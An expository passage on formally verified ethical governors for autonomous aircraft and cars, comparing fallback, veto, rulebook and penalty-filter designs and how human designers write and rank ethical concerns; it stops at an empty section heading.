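# Formally verified ethical governors that break rules only when no compliant plan exists

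## Background: aircraft rules, rational agents and model checking

An ethical governor is the part of an autonomous system that assesses proposed actions or plans on ethical grounds before the system carries them out. Some governors are only a fallback, used when the system has followed the rules of its domain, such as the rules of the air, and this has failed. The system then turns to a ranked list of ethical concerns. For example, suppose an unmanned aircraft meets another aircraft head-on. It turns right, as the rules require, but its sensors still report the other aircraft dead ahead. Its program contains only plans that comply with the rules, and these would make it turn right again.

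### The pilot's discretion

In the United Kingdom, *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, in the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rulebook, legally requires two aircraft approaching head-on, with danger of collision, to each turn right. The rule works because both aircraft follow it and so move apart. If one turns left instead, both end up on the same side and may keep closing.

A human pilot would then try something else, and the law allows it. The CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities* lets the pilot-in-command depart from the rules where this is absolutely necessary for safety. Under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, nothing in the rules relieves the pilot of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision. Article 249 of the Air Navigation Order, in the part headed *Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties*, makes a departure lawful to the extent necessary to avoid immediate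 danger, and requires the pilot to report it in writing within ten days. In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes a similar exception for in-flight emergencies that require immediate action, and eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the same permission to the remote pilot of a small drone. Regulators sometimes recommend a departure in advance. The British Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RI 2024 04* (2024) passes on CAA advice that civil pilots should take timely action to avoid aircraft in close formation, even contrary to the ordinary right-of-way rules.

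Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster of the University of Liverpool started from this discretion in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). They observed that society assumes the operator of a car or a crewed aircraft meets its ethical standards, and that a pilot will disregard the rules of the air to preserve human life. Society has to assume this because nobody can determine a human being's behaviour in advance. The researchers called these expectations "unwritten limits", which is only partly right, since the clauses above put the permission in writing. The clauses still leave the pilot to notice that the right turn is not working, think of an alternative, and decide which of several bad options is the least bad. A program lacks this judgement unless an engineer supplies it by settling beforehand what counts as failure and which harms outweigh which.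 However, other people can inspect the program, unlike a pilot's intentions.

The law permits necessary departures from the rules, so "breaking the rules" here means departing from the rules given to the agent, whether or not the departure is illegal. A compliant plan breaks none of those rules.

Human operators are also losing direct control of the aircraft. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a framework, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), flight coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly, and industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final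 rule. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. The drone would still need a way to respond if a pilot failed to yield, and a coordinator who cannot steer it would struggle to depart from the rules at the last second.

### The hybrid architecture

Judgement of this kind needs an identifiable place in the software. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a three-layer design that many autonomous systems share. The bottom layer is the hardware, including the sensors and the propulsion. Above it, conventional controllers such as an autopilot manage continuous quantities like heading and speed. The top layer is a rational agent, a program that makes the high-level decisions and has explicit reasons for them. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there. The agent becomes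 involved again if the destination changes, or if a fault or another unexpected situation occurs. The architecture is hybrid because it combines discrete decisions with continuous control.

The separation makes verification feasible. A controller can pass through a huge, potentially infinite, range of conditions. The agent rarely works with exact sensor values and instead receives on/off alerts, such as when a quantity crosses a threshold, so it faces a discrete set of situations that a computer can search. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore assign formal verification to the agent, mathematical analysis and simulated testing to the controllers, and testing in real environments to the hardware. Dennis and colleagues add that certification authorities already know the lower-level controllers from non-autonomous vehicles, so the new analysis can focus on the agent.

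The top layer could be a neural network instead of a symbolic program, but the reasons for a neural network's choices are often opaque. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that rational, symbolic components make a system's executive decisions so that engineers can verify them.

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

The most common kind of rational agent is the BDI agent, named for beliefs, desires and intentions. These are technical terms and don't imply that the program has a mind. A belief is a statement that the program stores about itself or its surroundings, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A desire, or goal, is a long-term aim, and an intention is a goal that the agent is actively pursuing. How the agent acts on a goal depends on its plans. In a typical BDI language, a programmer writes these plans in advance.

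A plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. One of the take-off plans of Dennis and colleagues goes, in words, as follows:

- **Trigger:** the agent has the goal of completing its mission.
- **Guard:** the agent believes that it has polled the vehicle's sensors, that all is well, and that it has a route.
- **Body:** hand the route to the control system.

The agent considers a plan when its trigger occurs, and the plan applies only if its guard holds at that moment. The body is a stack of steps, which can include new goals, changes of belief and instructions to the lower layers. If the agent comes to believe that its brakes have failed, "all is well" no longer holds, so the guard fails and the plan does not apply. If no plan for a goal applies, an ordinary BDI agent cannot pursue that goal.

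The example also shows how the program can form a false belief. It infers "all is well" when it has no belief that the brakes have failed. If the brakes and the brake sensor had both failed, the program would still infer that all is well, and the aircraft would set off.

### Model checking

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) defines formal verification as assessing whether a specification written in formal logic is true of a system. Model checking does this by exhaustive search. In a toy example, an aircraft on the ground can be parked or taxiing, with or without clearance from the tower to taxi. It starts parked without clearance, receives clearance, taxis, and then parks as the clearance lapses. This gives three states, joined in a loop.

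The property to check is "always, if the aircraft is taxiing, then it has clearance". Logicians write this as □(P ⇒ Q), where P is "the aircraft is taxiing" and Q is "the aircraft has clearance". The model checker begins at the first state, follows every transition, and tests the conditional in each state it reaches. P is false in the two parked states, so the conditional holds trivially there. In the taxiing state, P and Q are both true. These are the only reachable states, so the property holds for every possible run, including runs that repeat the loop for ever.

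If the tower can withdraw clearance while the aircraft is moving, the model gains a fourth state, taxiing without clearance, in which P is true and Q is false. The checker reaches this state and returns the path to it (parked, cleared, taxiing, clearance withdrawn) as a counterexample. An engineer running ordinary tests would find the fault only by happening to withdraw clearance while the aircraft was taxiing.

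Model checking is often done on an abstract model of the program that somebody has built by hand, and the result applies to the program only as far as the model is faithful. Fisher, Dennis and Webster check the program itself. Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), extends a Java model checker that uses a modified virtual machine to explore all executions, and it adds logical vocabulary for beliefs, goals and intentions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still uses this approach because AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation, and does so offline, without reducing the agent's performance.

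### What "the agent believes" adds

Fisher, Dennis and Webster applied the method to a small subset of the rules of the air. Their version of the head-on rule requires that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes the aircraft's direction is to the right. Because both conditions concern the agent's beliefs, the property can hold while the aircraft flies straight into an intruder that its sensors have missed, and it can fail when no other aircraft is near.

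They give two reasons for accepting this. The practical reason is that nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. The other is a comparison with people, who are generally thought to have acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. A property about beliefs separates an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option from one that does so unknowingly, and the method aims to exclude the first case.

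The search still has to account for the outside world, because perceptions trigger much of what the agent does. The engineers first work out which perceptions the program could receive. AJPF then explores every combination of them, with one branch where a given perception arrives and another where it does not. In one example, a rescue robot searches a disaster area, and researchers verified that whenever it believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. This property holds even if the sensors miss a survivor under the rubble. To conclude that the robot will either find the person or leave an area that really is empty, one must also assume that the sensors are accurate. The model checker does not establish this, so the assumption needs other support.

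Proofs of this kind can also reveal conflicts among the rules. One rule in the same subset requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Read literally, this rule conflicts with the head-on rule whenever two aircraft meet there. The formal version avoids the conflict by applying the left-turn rule only to turns made for navigation.

For the opening example, though, a successful proof of the head-on property brings no relief. It guarantees that the agent keeps to the right for as long as it believes that the other aircraft is approaching, including when the right turn has already failed. A more general principle from the same article runs into a related difficulty. If the agent believes that achieving some goal φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ:

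B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

B means "the agent believes", ◊ "at some future moment", and I "the agent intends". The principle is sensible when a good option exists. But if the agent believes every option leads to something bad, the principle forbids them all, even though an aircraft that does nothing still has an intruder in front of it.

### The claim of 2013 and 2016

Dennis and colleagues replaced the prohibition with a comparison of plans. Their 2013 prototype is a BDI language, Ethan, with example programs for unmanned aircraft. When an agent runs out of plans for a goal, it asks an external planner for new ones, each with a list of the ethical concerns it risks violating, and selects the most ethical. According to the paper's abstract, the agent behaves unethically only when no more ethical option is available.

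*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), a journal article by the same four authors in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, extended the work. According to its abstract, the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". The added qualification about beliefs makes the claim match the method, since AJPF checks choices against beliefs and a planner's forecast of harm can be wrong.

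Later papers describe this result differently. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only because all the other options were worse. This is slightly too strong, because two plans can be equally unethical under Ethan's ordering, and the agent may then take either. It is more accurate to say that no available plan was more ethical. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites the work as evidence that formal verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy". Any statement of the claim should include that qualification, because "more ethical" here means that a plan violates fewer or less grave principles under a ranking that people have set for the agent, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) recounts.

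For this claim, Dennis and colleagues also assume that the agent's existing plans are ethical by default and that someone has formally verified that they match the rules of the air at all times. Fisher, Dennis and Webster checked what they call a very small subset of those rules, so a builder would have to do most of that verification before using the fallback as intended. "Available" refers to the plans the agent has, so if the planner fails to propose a safer manoeuvre, the agent can fly a worse one and still satisfy the claim.

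## Choosing where the ethical layer acts

Ethan uses ethical reasoning only after ordinary rule-following has failed. An engineer could instead check each finished command just before the vehicle carries it out, or make ethics part of every choice. Where the ethical layer acts determines which plans get an ethical assessment. It also affects what happens when every option is bad and how much of the behaviour an engineer can verify.

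### Vetoing an action

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning was a governor for autonomous weapons that Ronald Arkin and colleagues built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within set bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the actuators and the software that proposes behaviour, so a lethal command has to pass through it.

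When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor readings, target information and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then tests these statements against a set of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and change only with two-key permission, while others come from the mission's rules of engagement. If any active prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none applies, it looks for an obligation, meaning an active rule that requires the attack. If it finds none, it blocks the attack, even if the attack is permitted.

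An attack that passes both tests goes to a collateral damage estimator. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon, discards every release position that would break a prohibition, and keeps the position with the least expected damage. It then compares that damage with the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. In the prototype's hypothetical table, a target at level 2 justifies low collateral damage but not medium, and only level 5 justifies high. If the damage is too great, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack and the robot resumes its mission. The planning software receives the reason for the block so that it or a human commander can look for an alternative.

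Arkin and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stands near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a weapon release position that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die. The system weighs harms against each other only among options that break no prohibition. It also depends on identifying targets accurately, and the scenarios supplied that information in advance.

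A veto suits this task because the robot can always refrain from firing, which the governor treats as acceptable. A moving vehicle may have no such option. Dennis and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a person, and continuing risks hitting a crewed aircraft. A governor that strictly prohibits all these harms must reject all three options. Without brakes, the unmanned aircraft then keeps rolling towards the crewed one, risking the outcome the researchers rank as worst.

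Asking the planner to try again doesn't help if every plan it can offer risks some harm. The builder could specify an emergency default, such as "turn left", but this fixes the choice in advance for every situation, even when someone is standing on the left.

A veto is simple to verify because an engineer only has to show that no action matching a prohibition reaches the actuators. The engineer can check each action without comparing it with alternatives. But the veto depends on the system's evidence, so if the system fails to recognise a hospital, the prohibition on attacking hospitals will not stop an attack on it.

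### Holding ethics in reserve

Dennis and colleagues cite Turilli's argument for hard constraints. He argues that people can disregard an ethical rule and face punishment, but the threat of punishment doesn't affect a machine, so its designers have to prohibit the action before it happens. Dennis and colleagues kept the idea of checking before acting but moved the governor inside the agent, where it operates before the agent chooses a plan. They also made the ethical concerns soft constraints, which the agent may violate when no other option is more ethical. In the brake-failure case, their agent turns left.

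As long as an ordinary plan applies and seems to be working, the agent does not assess whether the plan is ethical, on the assumption that engineers have already verified it.

Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) distinguish implicitly ethical agents, which do not use their autonomy to make moral judgements, from explicitly ethical agents, which do. They prefer implicitly ethical agents because people can evaluate the moral choices while building the agent and give assurances about what it will do. Explicit reasoning becomes necessary when the setting is too unpredictable or complex to do this. This is a general reason for the division of work in a fallback governor, which uses the implicit approach for normal operation and the explicit one for exceptions.

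The division also limits the role of components that are hard to verify. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* notes that exceptional circumstances may call for planning or learning techniques, which are inherently hard to verify. Because Ethan's planner only proposes plans, engineers can verify the agent's choice without verifying how the planner generates them.

### Reasoning about every decision

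Some systems treat every decision as an ethical one. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, calls these global ethical systems and distinguishes them from constraint-based systems, in which one subsystem guides or constrains the others. GenEth, which learns an ethical principle from the judgements of professional ethicists, is an example of continuous ethical reasoning. Its developers connected it to a simulated care robot with six possible actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication or notifying an overseer. The robot continually evaluates these actions using features that include harm, respect for autonomy and its own readiness. Recharging is an ethical choice too, because a robot with a flat battery cannot help the patient.

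Different ethical features need different kinds of evidence. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that a simulation can predict collisions but is of little use for establishing risks to a person's free will. Simulating information flows may reveal privacy risks on social media, but is unlikely to be enough within a family. Dennis and Fisher therefore propose several evidential reasoners, each responsible for one feature, that report to a single ethical arbiter. An example in Dennis's slides has separate reasoners for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness.

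Rafael Cardoso and colleagues turned this into a general-purpose framework in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). Their governor consists of three types of abstract agent: an evidential reasoner, an arbiter and an execution agent. They implemented the framework in Jason, a widely used BDI language, and tested it in two case studies. One arbiter used utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and the other used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The design isn't limited to emergencies, so a builder can run the governor on every decision.

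When every option is bad, the outcome depends on the arbiter. A utilitarian arbiter can still pick the option with the best balance of consequences, but a deontic arbiter with strict prohibitions may find all options forbidden, which brings back the problem with the veto. One remedy is to generate more options. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues place ethical reasoning in a separate layer above the robot's controller. This layer can generate its own alternatives as well as judge those it receives. Having more options makes it more likely that at least one is harmless, but the arbiter still needs a way to choose if none is.

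The arbiter is the easier part to verify. If its inputs are logical statements, a model checker can explore every combination of them and test the resulting choice. The evidential reasoners need separate assurance, and a dignity reasoner would be much harder to test than a distance sensor. Ethical reasoning also takes time, and a system that prevents accidents has only fractions of a second to deliberate, whereas one that advises a committee may have minutes. Much of this reasoning would go into decisions with nothing ethical at stake, such as whether to answer the front door.

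### Adding an ethical agent and a human driver

In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions* (2021), Alves, Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture for road vehicles with two agents and a human driver. The vehicle agent drives according to the rules of the road. The ethical agent monitors the traffic and the vehicle agent, and sends recommendations. The human driver must be ready to take over.

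The ethical agent gives each candidate plan a utility, a number for how good its outcome is. Keeping other road users safe and keeping the passengers safe each score 10. Obeying the traffic rules scores 9. Minor damage to the vehicle scores −1, and minor damage to something in the surroundings, such as a traffic sign, scores −2.

In one example, the car has a green light but a pedestrian is hurrying across. Braking keeps the pedestrian safe and scores 10. Driving on respects the green light and scores 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. In the other example, a car is also close behind. The agent has one plan for the pedestrian's safety and one for the passengers' safety, each scoring 10. It treats the tie as a dilemma and hands control to the human. This follows the German ethics code for automated driving, under which genuine dilemmas over human life cannot be programmed in a way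 that is ethically beyond question.

The handover is the weakest part of the design. A driver who may not have been paying attention has to resolve a dilemma while a pedestrian is already in the road. The trigger, a tie between the plans' scores, is also a poor measure of how serious the situation is. The agent would call on the driver needlessly when two harmless plans tie, unless it tries another plan first, but it would recommend the higher-scoring of two harmful plans without involving the driver.

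Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented the architecture. They planned to write it in Gwendolen, the language on which Ethan is based, and to check it with AJPF. A proof that the car behaves ethically would have to cover the vehicle agent as well as the ethical agent, and the messages between them, because the vehicle agent can request a different recommendation or dismiss the one it receives.

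### Making rule-breaking part of ordinary choice

Other researchers include rule violations in the calculation that selects a route, an action or a plan. A minimum-violation planner looks for a way to reach the goal that breaks the rules as little as possible, with graver rules taking precedence. Andrea Censi and colleagues (2019) developed a version of this for self-driving cars, called rulebooks. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and the rules are ordered by priority, though some pairs may be unranked. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on a higher-priority rule.

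Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid centre line. Crossing violates the lane rule, but staying in the lane violates the higher-priority rule against collisions, so the car crosses. If it could also stop in time without breaking any rule, it would stop, because no other trajectory could do better on any rule. Rulebooks can therefore confine rule-breaking to cases where no compliant trajectory exists, without a separate emergency mode. They also measure the degree of each violation, whereas Ethan records only whether a plan violates a concern. However, the planner can compare only the trajectories it generates, so a proof about the ordering does not show that the planner found the best trajectory.

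Learned policies need a different arrangement because nobody has written down their reasons for acting. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold et al., 2026) describes an existing technique called shielding, in which a filter restricts or corrects a learned policy's actions to enforce a formal safety specification. A shield imposes hard limits, whereas the normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues is more flexible. It uses a theorem prover to determine which of the agent's possible actions comply with a set of norms, and the learned policy chooses among them. If no action complies, the supervisor identifies the lesser evils. Engineers can inspect the norms and the logic, but the policy's preferences among permitted actions are still learned.

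Batzorig and colleagues propose a softer filter of their own. If u₀ is the action that the controller proposes, the filter carries out the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

The first term measures how far the filter departs from the proposal. Ψ is the weighted sum of all norm violations, and η sets how much they count. The filter gives an answer even when every action violates a norm, and that answer never has a higher violation score than the original proposal, because the filter can always leave the proposal unchanged.

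But the filter can break a norm even when a compliant action exists. Suppose the controller proposes no turn (u₀ = 0) and a norm requires a right turn of at least 1 unit, so that Ψ(u) is the shortfall, 1 − u, for any smaller turn. With η = 1, the quantity the filter minimizes is 1 for both the full 1-unit turn and no turn, but 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 for half a turn, so the filter selects half a turn. In a head-on encounter, that might not clear the other aircraft. The filter selects the full turn only if η is at least 2. A builder who wants rule-breaking to be a last resort would need to show that η is large enough for every norm and situation.

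*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier BDI systems whose agents weigh norms against other considerations. In one, N-2APL, agents may drop goals or violate norms when they cannot satisfy them all, and one high-priority item outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. In another, ν-BDI, agents decide which norms to violate and select plans for the greatest utility. Both systems required changes to the underlying BDI platform.

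Winikoff and colleagues' method works with unmodified platforms. It converts each norm into a goal with separate plans for complying and violating, and attaches the consequences to each plan. Their example is a commuter who must buy a train ticket or risk a fine. A ticket costs 1 unit, and the anticipated fine, after allowing for the chance of not getting caught, costs 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5 the ticket effectively costs 0.5, so the agent buys it, but with a factor of 2 it effectively costs 2, so the agent travels without one.

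In the second case the agent breaks the rule even though it could easily have complied, which is what a fallback governor is meant to prevent. This behaviour is useful for simulating how people respond to rules, but it would not fit the legal exceptions for pilots, which require necessity or immediate danger.

The method always yields a choice from a finite set of applicable plans, because the preferences cannot form a cycle, so there is always a plan to which no other is preferred. Winikoff and colleagues demonstrated the method by running an example, but did not model check it. The method also has trouble with prohibitions on outcomes, because BDI platforms do not predict whether a course of action will cause an outcome. The suggested workaround is to prohibit the action that leads to the outcome, such as boarding the train without a ticket. That is difficult for "do not collide with people",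 since almost any manoeuvre can cause a collision if made in the wrong place. Ethan avoids this problem by having the planner predict which concerns each plan may violate.

Recent neuro-symbolic governors combine learned components with explicit rules. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues introduced GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment), which separates reasoning about norms from decisions about how to achieve a goal. According to Batzorig and colleagues, governors of this type pair learned risk assessment with symbolic reasoning about obligations, so that people can interpret and contest the results. The symbolic part is the natural one to verify formally, but correct rules could still produce a wrong conclusion if the risk assessment is mistaken.

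### Comparing the designs

| Design | When ethical reasoning runs | If every option is bad | What engineers can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto (Arkin's governor) | On each proposed lethal action | Blocks them all | That no action matching a prohibition passes, given the evidence |
| Fallback (Ethan) | When ordinary plans are missing or have failed | Takes a plan that no available plan beats | Ordinary plans against the rules, and the fallback choice against the ranking |
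| Evidential reasoners and arbiter | On every decision, if the builder wishes | Depends on the arbiter's ethical theory | The arbiter's choice for each combination of evidence |
| Ethical agent and human driver (Alves and colleagues) | Throughout the journey | Recommends the highest utility, or may hand over after a tie | The agents' decisions, once someone implements them |
| Rulebooks | Whenever the planner compares trajectories | Takes the least-violating trajectory found | Properties of the ordering |
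| Normative supervisor | On each action of a learned policy | Identifies the lesser evils | The compliance check, but not the learned preferences |
| Norm-aware BDI agent (Winikoff and colleagues) | At plan choices that norms affect | Takes a plan with nothing preferred to it | Plan choice in principle, though so far only worked examples exist |
| Penalty filter (Batzorig and colleagues) | On each action | Takes the action with the lowest combined cost | That the violation score does not rise |

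The main advantage of the fallback is that it keeps the exceptional part of the system small. The governor compares a short list of plans under a fixed ranking, which suits exhaustive search. In normal operation it takes no time and cannot interfere with behaviour that engineers have already verified. The arrangement also resembles the law on pilots. Every ethically motivated departure from the rules passes through the same code, so the operator could log it there. These logs would help with the kind of report that British law requires from pilots.

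The main objection is that a fallback governor never examines a compliant plan while that plan still appears to be working. The green-light example of Alves and colleagues shows the danger. A car with an Ethan-style fallback and a rule that it may cross on green would keep driving towards a pedestrian, because its plan to cross still applies, and it would not detect a failure until too late. Verifying the car against its rules would not help, because the plan follows them. The assumption that ordinary plans are "ethical by default" overlooks the harm that legal behaviour can cause.

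A defender could blame the engineers' plan, because a better guard would fix the problem for pedestrians at junctions. If the guard required a clear junction as well as a green light, the plan would not apply when someone was crossing, and the agent would turn to another plan or to the fallback. But this repair works only for dangers that the engineers foresee, and the ethical governor is there to deal with the ones they don't.

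Ethan's ethical comparison is hard to extend to ordinary plans. The prototype already applies its plan order to all applicable plans, but the ordinary plans in the published examples have no annotations, so they count as violating nothing. Annotating them would require forecasting harm in each situation, which would bring back much of the work of reasoning about every decision. Annotations alone would not be enough either, because Ethan requests alternatives from the planner only when it has no applicable plans left to try. If the only applicable plan were a harmful ordinary one, the agent would have nothing to compare it with and would carry it out.

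Harm can also build up across actions that are individually acceptable, a problem that Batzorig and colleagues raise about governors in general. For example, a drone might fly past the same bedroom window fifty times and obey every rule of the air each time, so no plan would fail and the fallback would never start.

A builder can narrow the gap by running a continuous monitor for the most serious concerns, such as harm to people, and letting it suspend an ordinary plan and call the planner. The system would still use the full ranking only in exceptional cases. The monitor would need its own verification, and a false alarm could make the vehicle abandon a safe, lawful plan.

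## Writing the ethical concerns and ranking them

A fallback governor needs a ranked list of ethical concerns before the aircraft first flies. Dennis and colleagues leave the writing and ranking to people, so the agent chooses its own actions but not its concerns or their severity. They give an example list of four concerns for aircraft in civilian use: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself, and do not damage property. Harming people is the worst violation and damaging property the least bad.

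In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik trace the approach to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued that nobody can develop an absolute moral theory. He instead proposed a set of prima facie duties, such as non-injury, harm prevention and justice. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross left people to weigh their duties case by case, but Ethan's designers must weigh them in advance. Dennis gives a simple example ranking in which killing is worse than stealing, and stealing is worse than lying.

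### From general concerns to particular ones

Moral philosophers call a general concern such as "do not harm people" a formal concern. It applies almost anywhere, but it does not specify which outcomes count as harm in the agent's situation. For example, moving ten metres to the left might hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. Designers therefore turn each formal concern into substantive concerns, which are about particular outcomes in a particular context.

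In the prototype, each flight phase, such as taxiing or landing, is a context. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know every context beforehand and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. This lets them write the substantive concerns directly, without recording which formal concern each one came from. An entry has the form

E(c, φ, i)

where c is the context, φ is a concrete, observable outcome that would breach a formal concern in that context, and i is the rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. If φ₁ to φ₄ are outcomes that harm people, animals, the aircraft and property respectively, the entries are E(c, φ₁, 4), E(c, φ₂, 3), E(c, φ₃, 2) and E(c, φ₄, 1). A rank is only a position in an order, so an outcome of rank 4 is not "twice as bad" as one of rank 2.

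In the program, the context is a condition on the agent's beliefs. A cruising aircraft believes that its flight phase is "cruise". When its sensors report an intruder head-on, a plan changes this belief to "collision avoidance", which brings that phase's concerns into force. They all apply at once. Dennis and colleagues contrast this with contrary-to-duty obligations, such as having to apologise for breaking a promise, which arise only after someone has neglected another duty.

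The 2024 restatement in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* is more abstract. It writes a principle as Eφ, meaning that the agent considers it unethical to cause φ to be false or to allow this to happen. An agent can therefore violate a principle by doing nothing. An ethical policy is a pair

Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩

where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on them, though not necessarily a strict one. "Total" means that any two principles are comparable, and "not necessarily strict" means that they can tie. Every policy also includes an empty principle, Eφ₀, which always holds and is less grave than all the others. It serves as a baseline, so that allowing any unethical outcome is strictly worse than allowing none.

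The two versions use opposite conventions. In the 2013 version, φ is the bad outcome and a higher number means a worse violation. In the 2024 version, φ is the condition to preserve and a "greater" principle is less serious to violate, so property comes first in the written order and people come last. Confusing them could be dangerous. In the brake-failure scenario, the text of the 2013 paper gives damage to the agent's own aircraft rank 1 and collision with a crewed aircraft rank 4, but the printed program reverses these numbers. If an agent used the printed numbers and treated higher ranks as worse, it would continue towards the crewed aircraft.

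### Ranking rules of the air alongside harms

Dennis and colleagues wrote substantive concerns for three scenarios: the brake failure, the head-on intruder, and an aircraft that is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The ranks follow, and a dash means that the scenario does not include the concern.

| Outcome to avoid | Brake failure | Intruder | Low fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging own aircraft | 1 | – | 1 |
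| Breaking the turn-right rule | – | 2 | – |
| Breaking the 500-foot low-flying rule | – | 2 | 2 |
| Hitting airport hardware | 2 | – | – |
| Hitting objects on the ground | – | 3 | 3 |
| Damaging critical infrastructure | – | – | 4 |
| Hitting people | 3 | – | 5 |
| Hitting a crewed aircraft | 4 | 4 | – |

Two of the concerns are rules of the air. They have a low rank, so the agent will break them to avoid a collision, but a violation still counts against a plan. Without them, a plan that turned left for no reason would look as good as one that followed the rules. With them, the agent still tries to minimise rule-breaking when it has no compliant plan left. This only works for rules that somebody has included, and the intruder scenario includes just these two, so breaking any other rule of the air would not count against a plan.

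The table also departs from the formal ranking. Damage to the aircraft is formally worse than damage to property, but it ranks below damage to airport hardware in the brake-failure scenario and even below breaking the low-flying rule in the low-fuel scenario. This is defensible for an aircraft with nobody on board, since its owner can be expected to sacrifice it before someone else's property. Critical infrastructure is also property, yet it ranks just below people, perhaps because people depend on it. In these cases the designers made new moral judgements that the formal ranking did not settle, although Dennis and colleagues call the substantive policy a refinement of the formal one.

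They also had to decide what counts as a single concern. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that Ethan treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety. It adds that researchers lack an account of what makes a suitable basic concern, or of whether concerns form a hierarchy, with safety at the top, divided by whose safety is at risk. The choice affects how a planner behaves. In the intruder scenario, one of the plans is an emergency landing, but there is no entry for people on the ground, so a planner could record a risk to bystanders only as a collision with "objects on the ground".

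### Conflicts among the rules of the air

In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* (2012), Thomas Dubot of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA had already tried to work out what principles an autonomous aircraft should follow. He found five themes in the rules of the air: safety, priority between aircraft, communication with air traffic services, predictability, and emergency procedures. He cited a 2007 estimate that only 30% of the regulations for crewed aviation applied unchanged to unmanned aircraft, while 54% might apply or need revision and 16% did not apply. So a builder cannot simply copy the rulebook into the list of concerns.

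Dubot drafted eight rules based on these themes, performance targets for air traffic management, and proposed laws for robots. The first is to avoid injuring people. After that, the aircraft should obey authorised personnel, protect itself and human property, behave predictably, and follow the rules on priority between aircraft. The others concern honest identification, the performance of the whole air traffic system, and keeping a record of every action. Most rules have exceptions for conflicts with more important ones.

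He found several conflicts. An operator's order may contradict onboard sensors that show an imminent collision. An aircraft with right of way should hold its heading and speed, but doing so is dangerous if the other aircraft does not yield. Someone might also ask a cheap drone to crash deliberately to prevent a greater danger, although a crash has its own risks. In a more complicated case, an aircraft with people on board converges quickly on a drone. To protect those people, the drone violates the right of way of a second unmanned aircraft, even though it might collide with that aircraft and be destroyed.

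A ranking resolves such cases, but other airspace users could exploit it. A pilot who knows that drones will always move aside to protect human life can ignore their right of way. Dubot proposes using the drones' records to analyse such behaviour after the flight.

The order of the rules is also open to dispute. Dubot found it difficult to set clear priorities for so many kinds of aircraft and mission, except that safety should come first. Yet he proposed a simpler set of three rules that puts human orders above safety, because he thought the public would accept autonomous aircraft more readily if people could always overrule them. If a controller ordered a drone to descend into the path of an aircraft that only the drone had detected, the drone would refuse under the eight rules but obey under the three. It would be following its ranking in both cases, so showing that an agent follows its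 ranking doesn't settle whether the ranking is right.

### Annotating the plans

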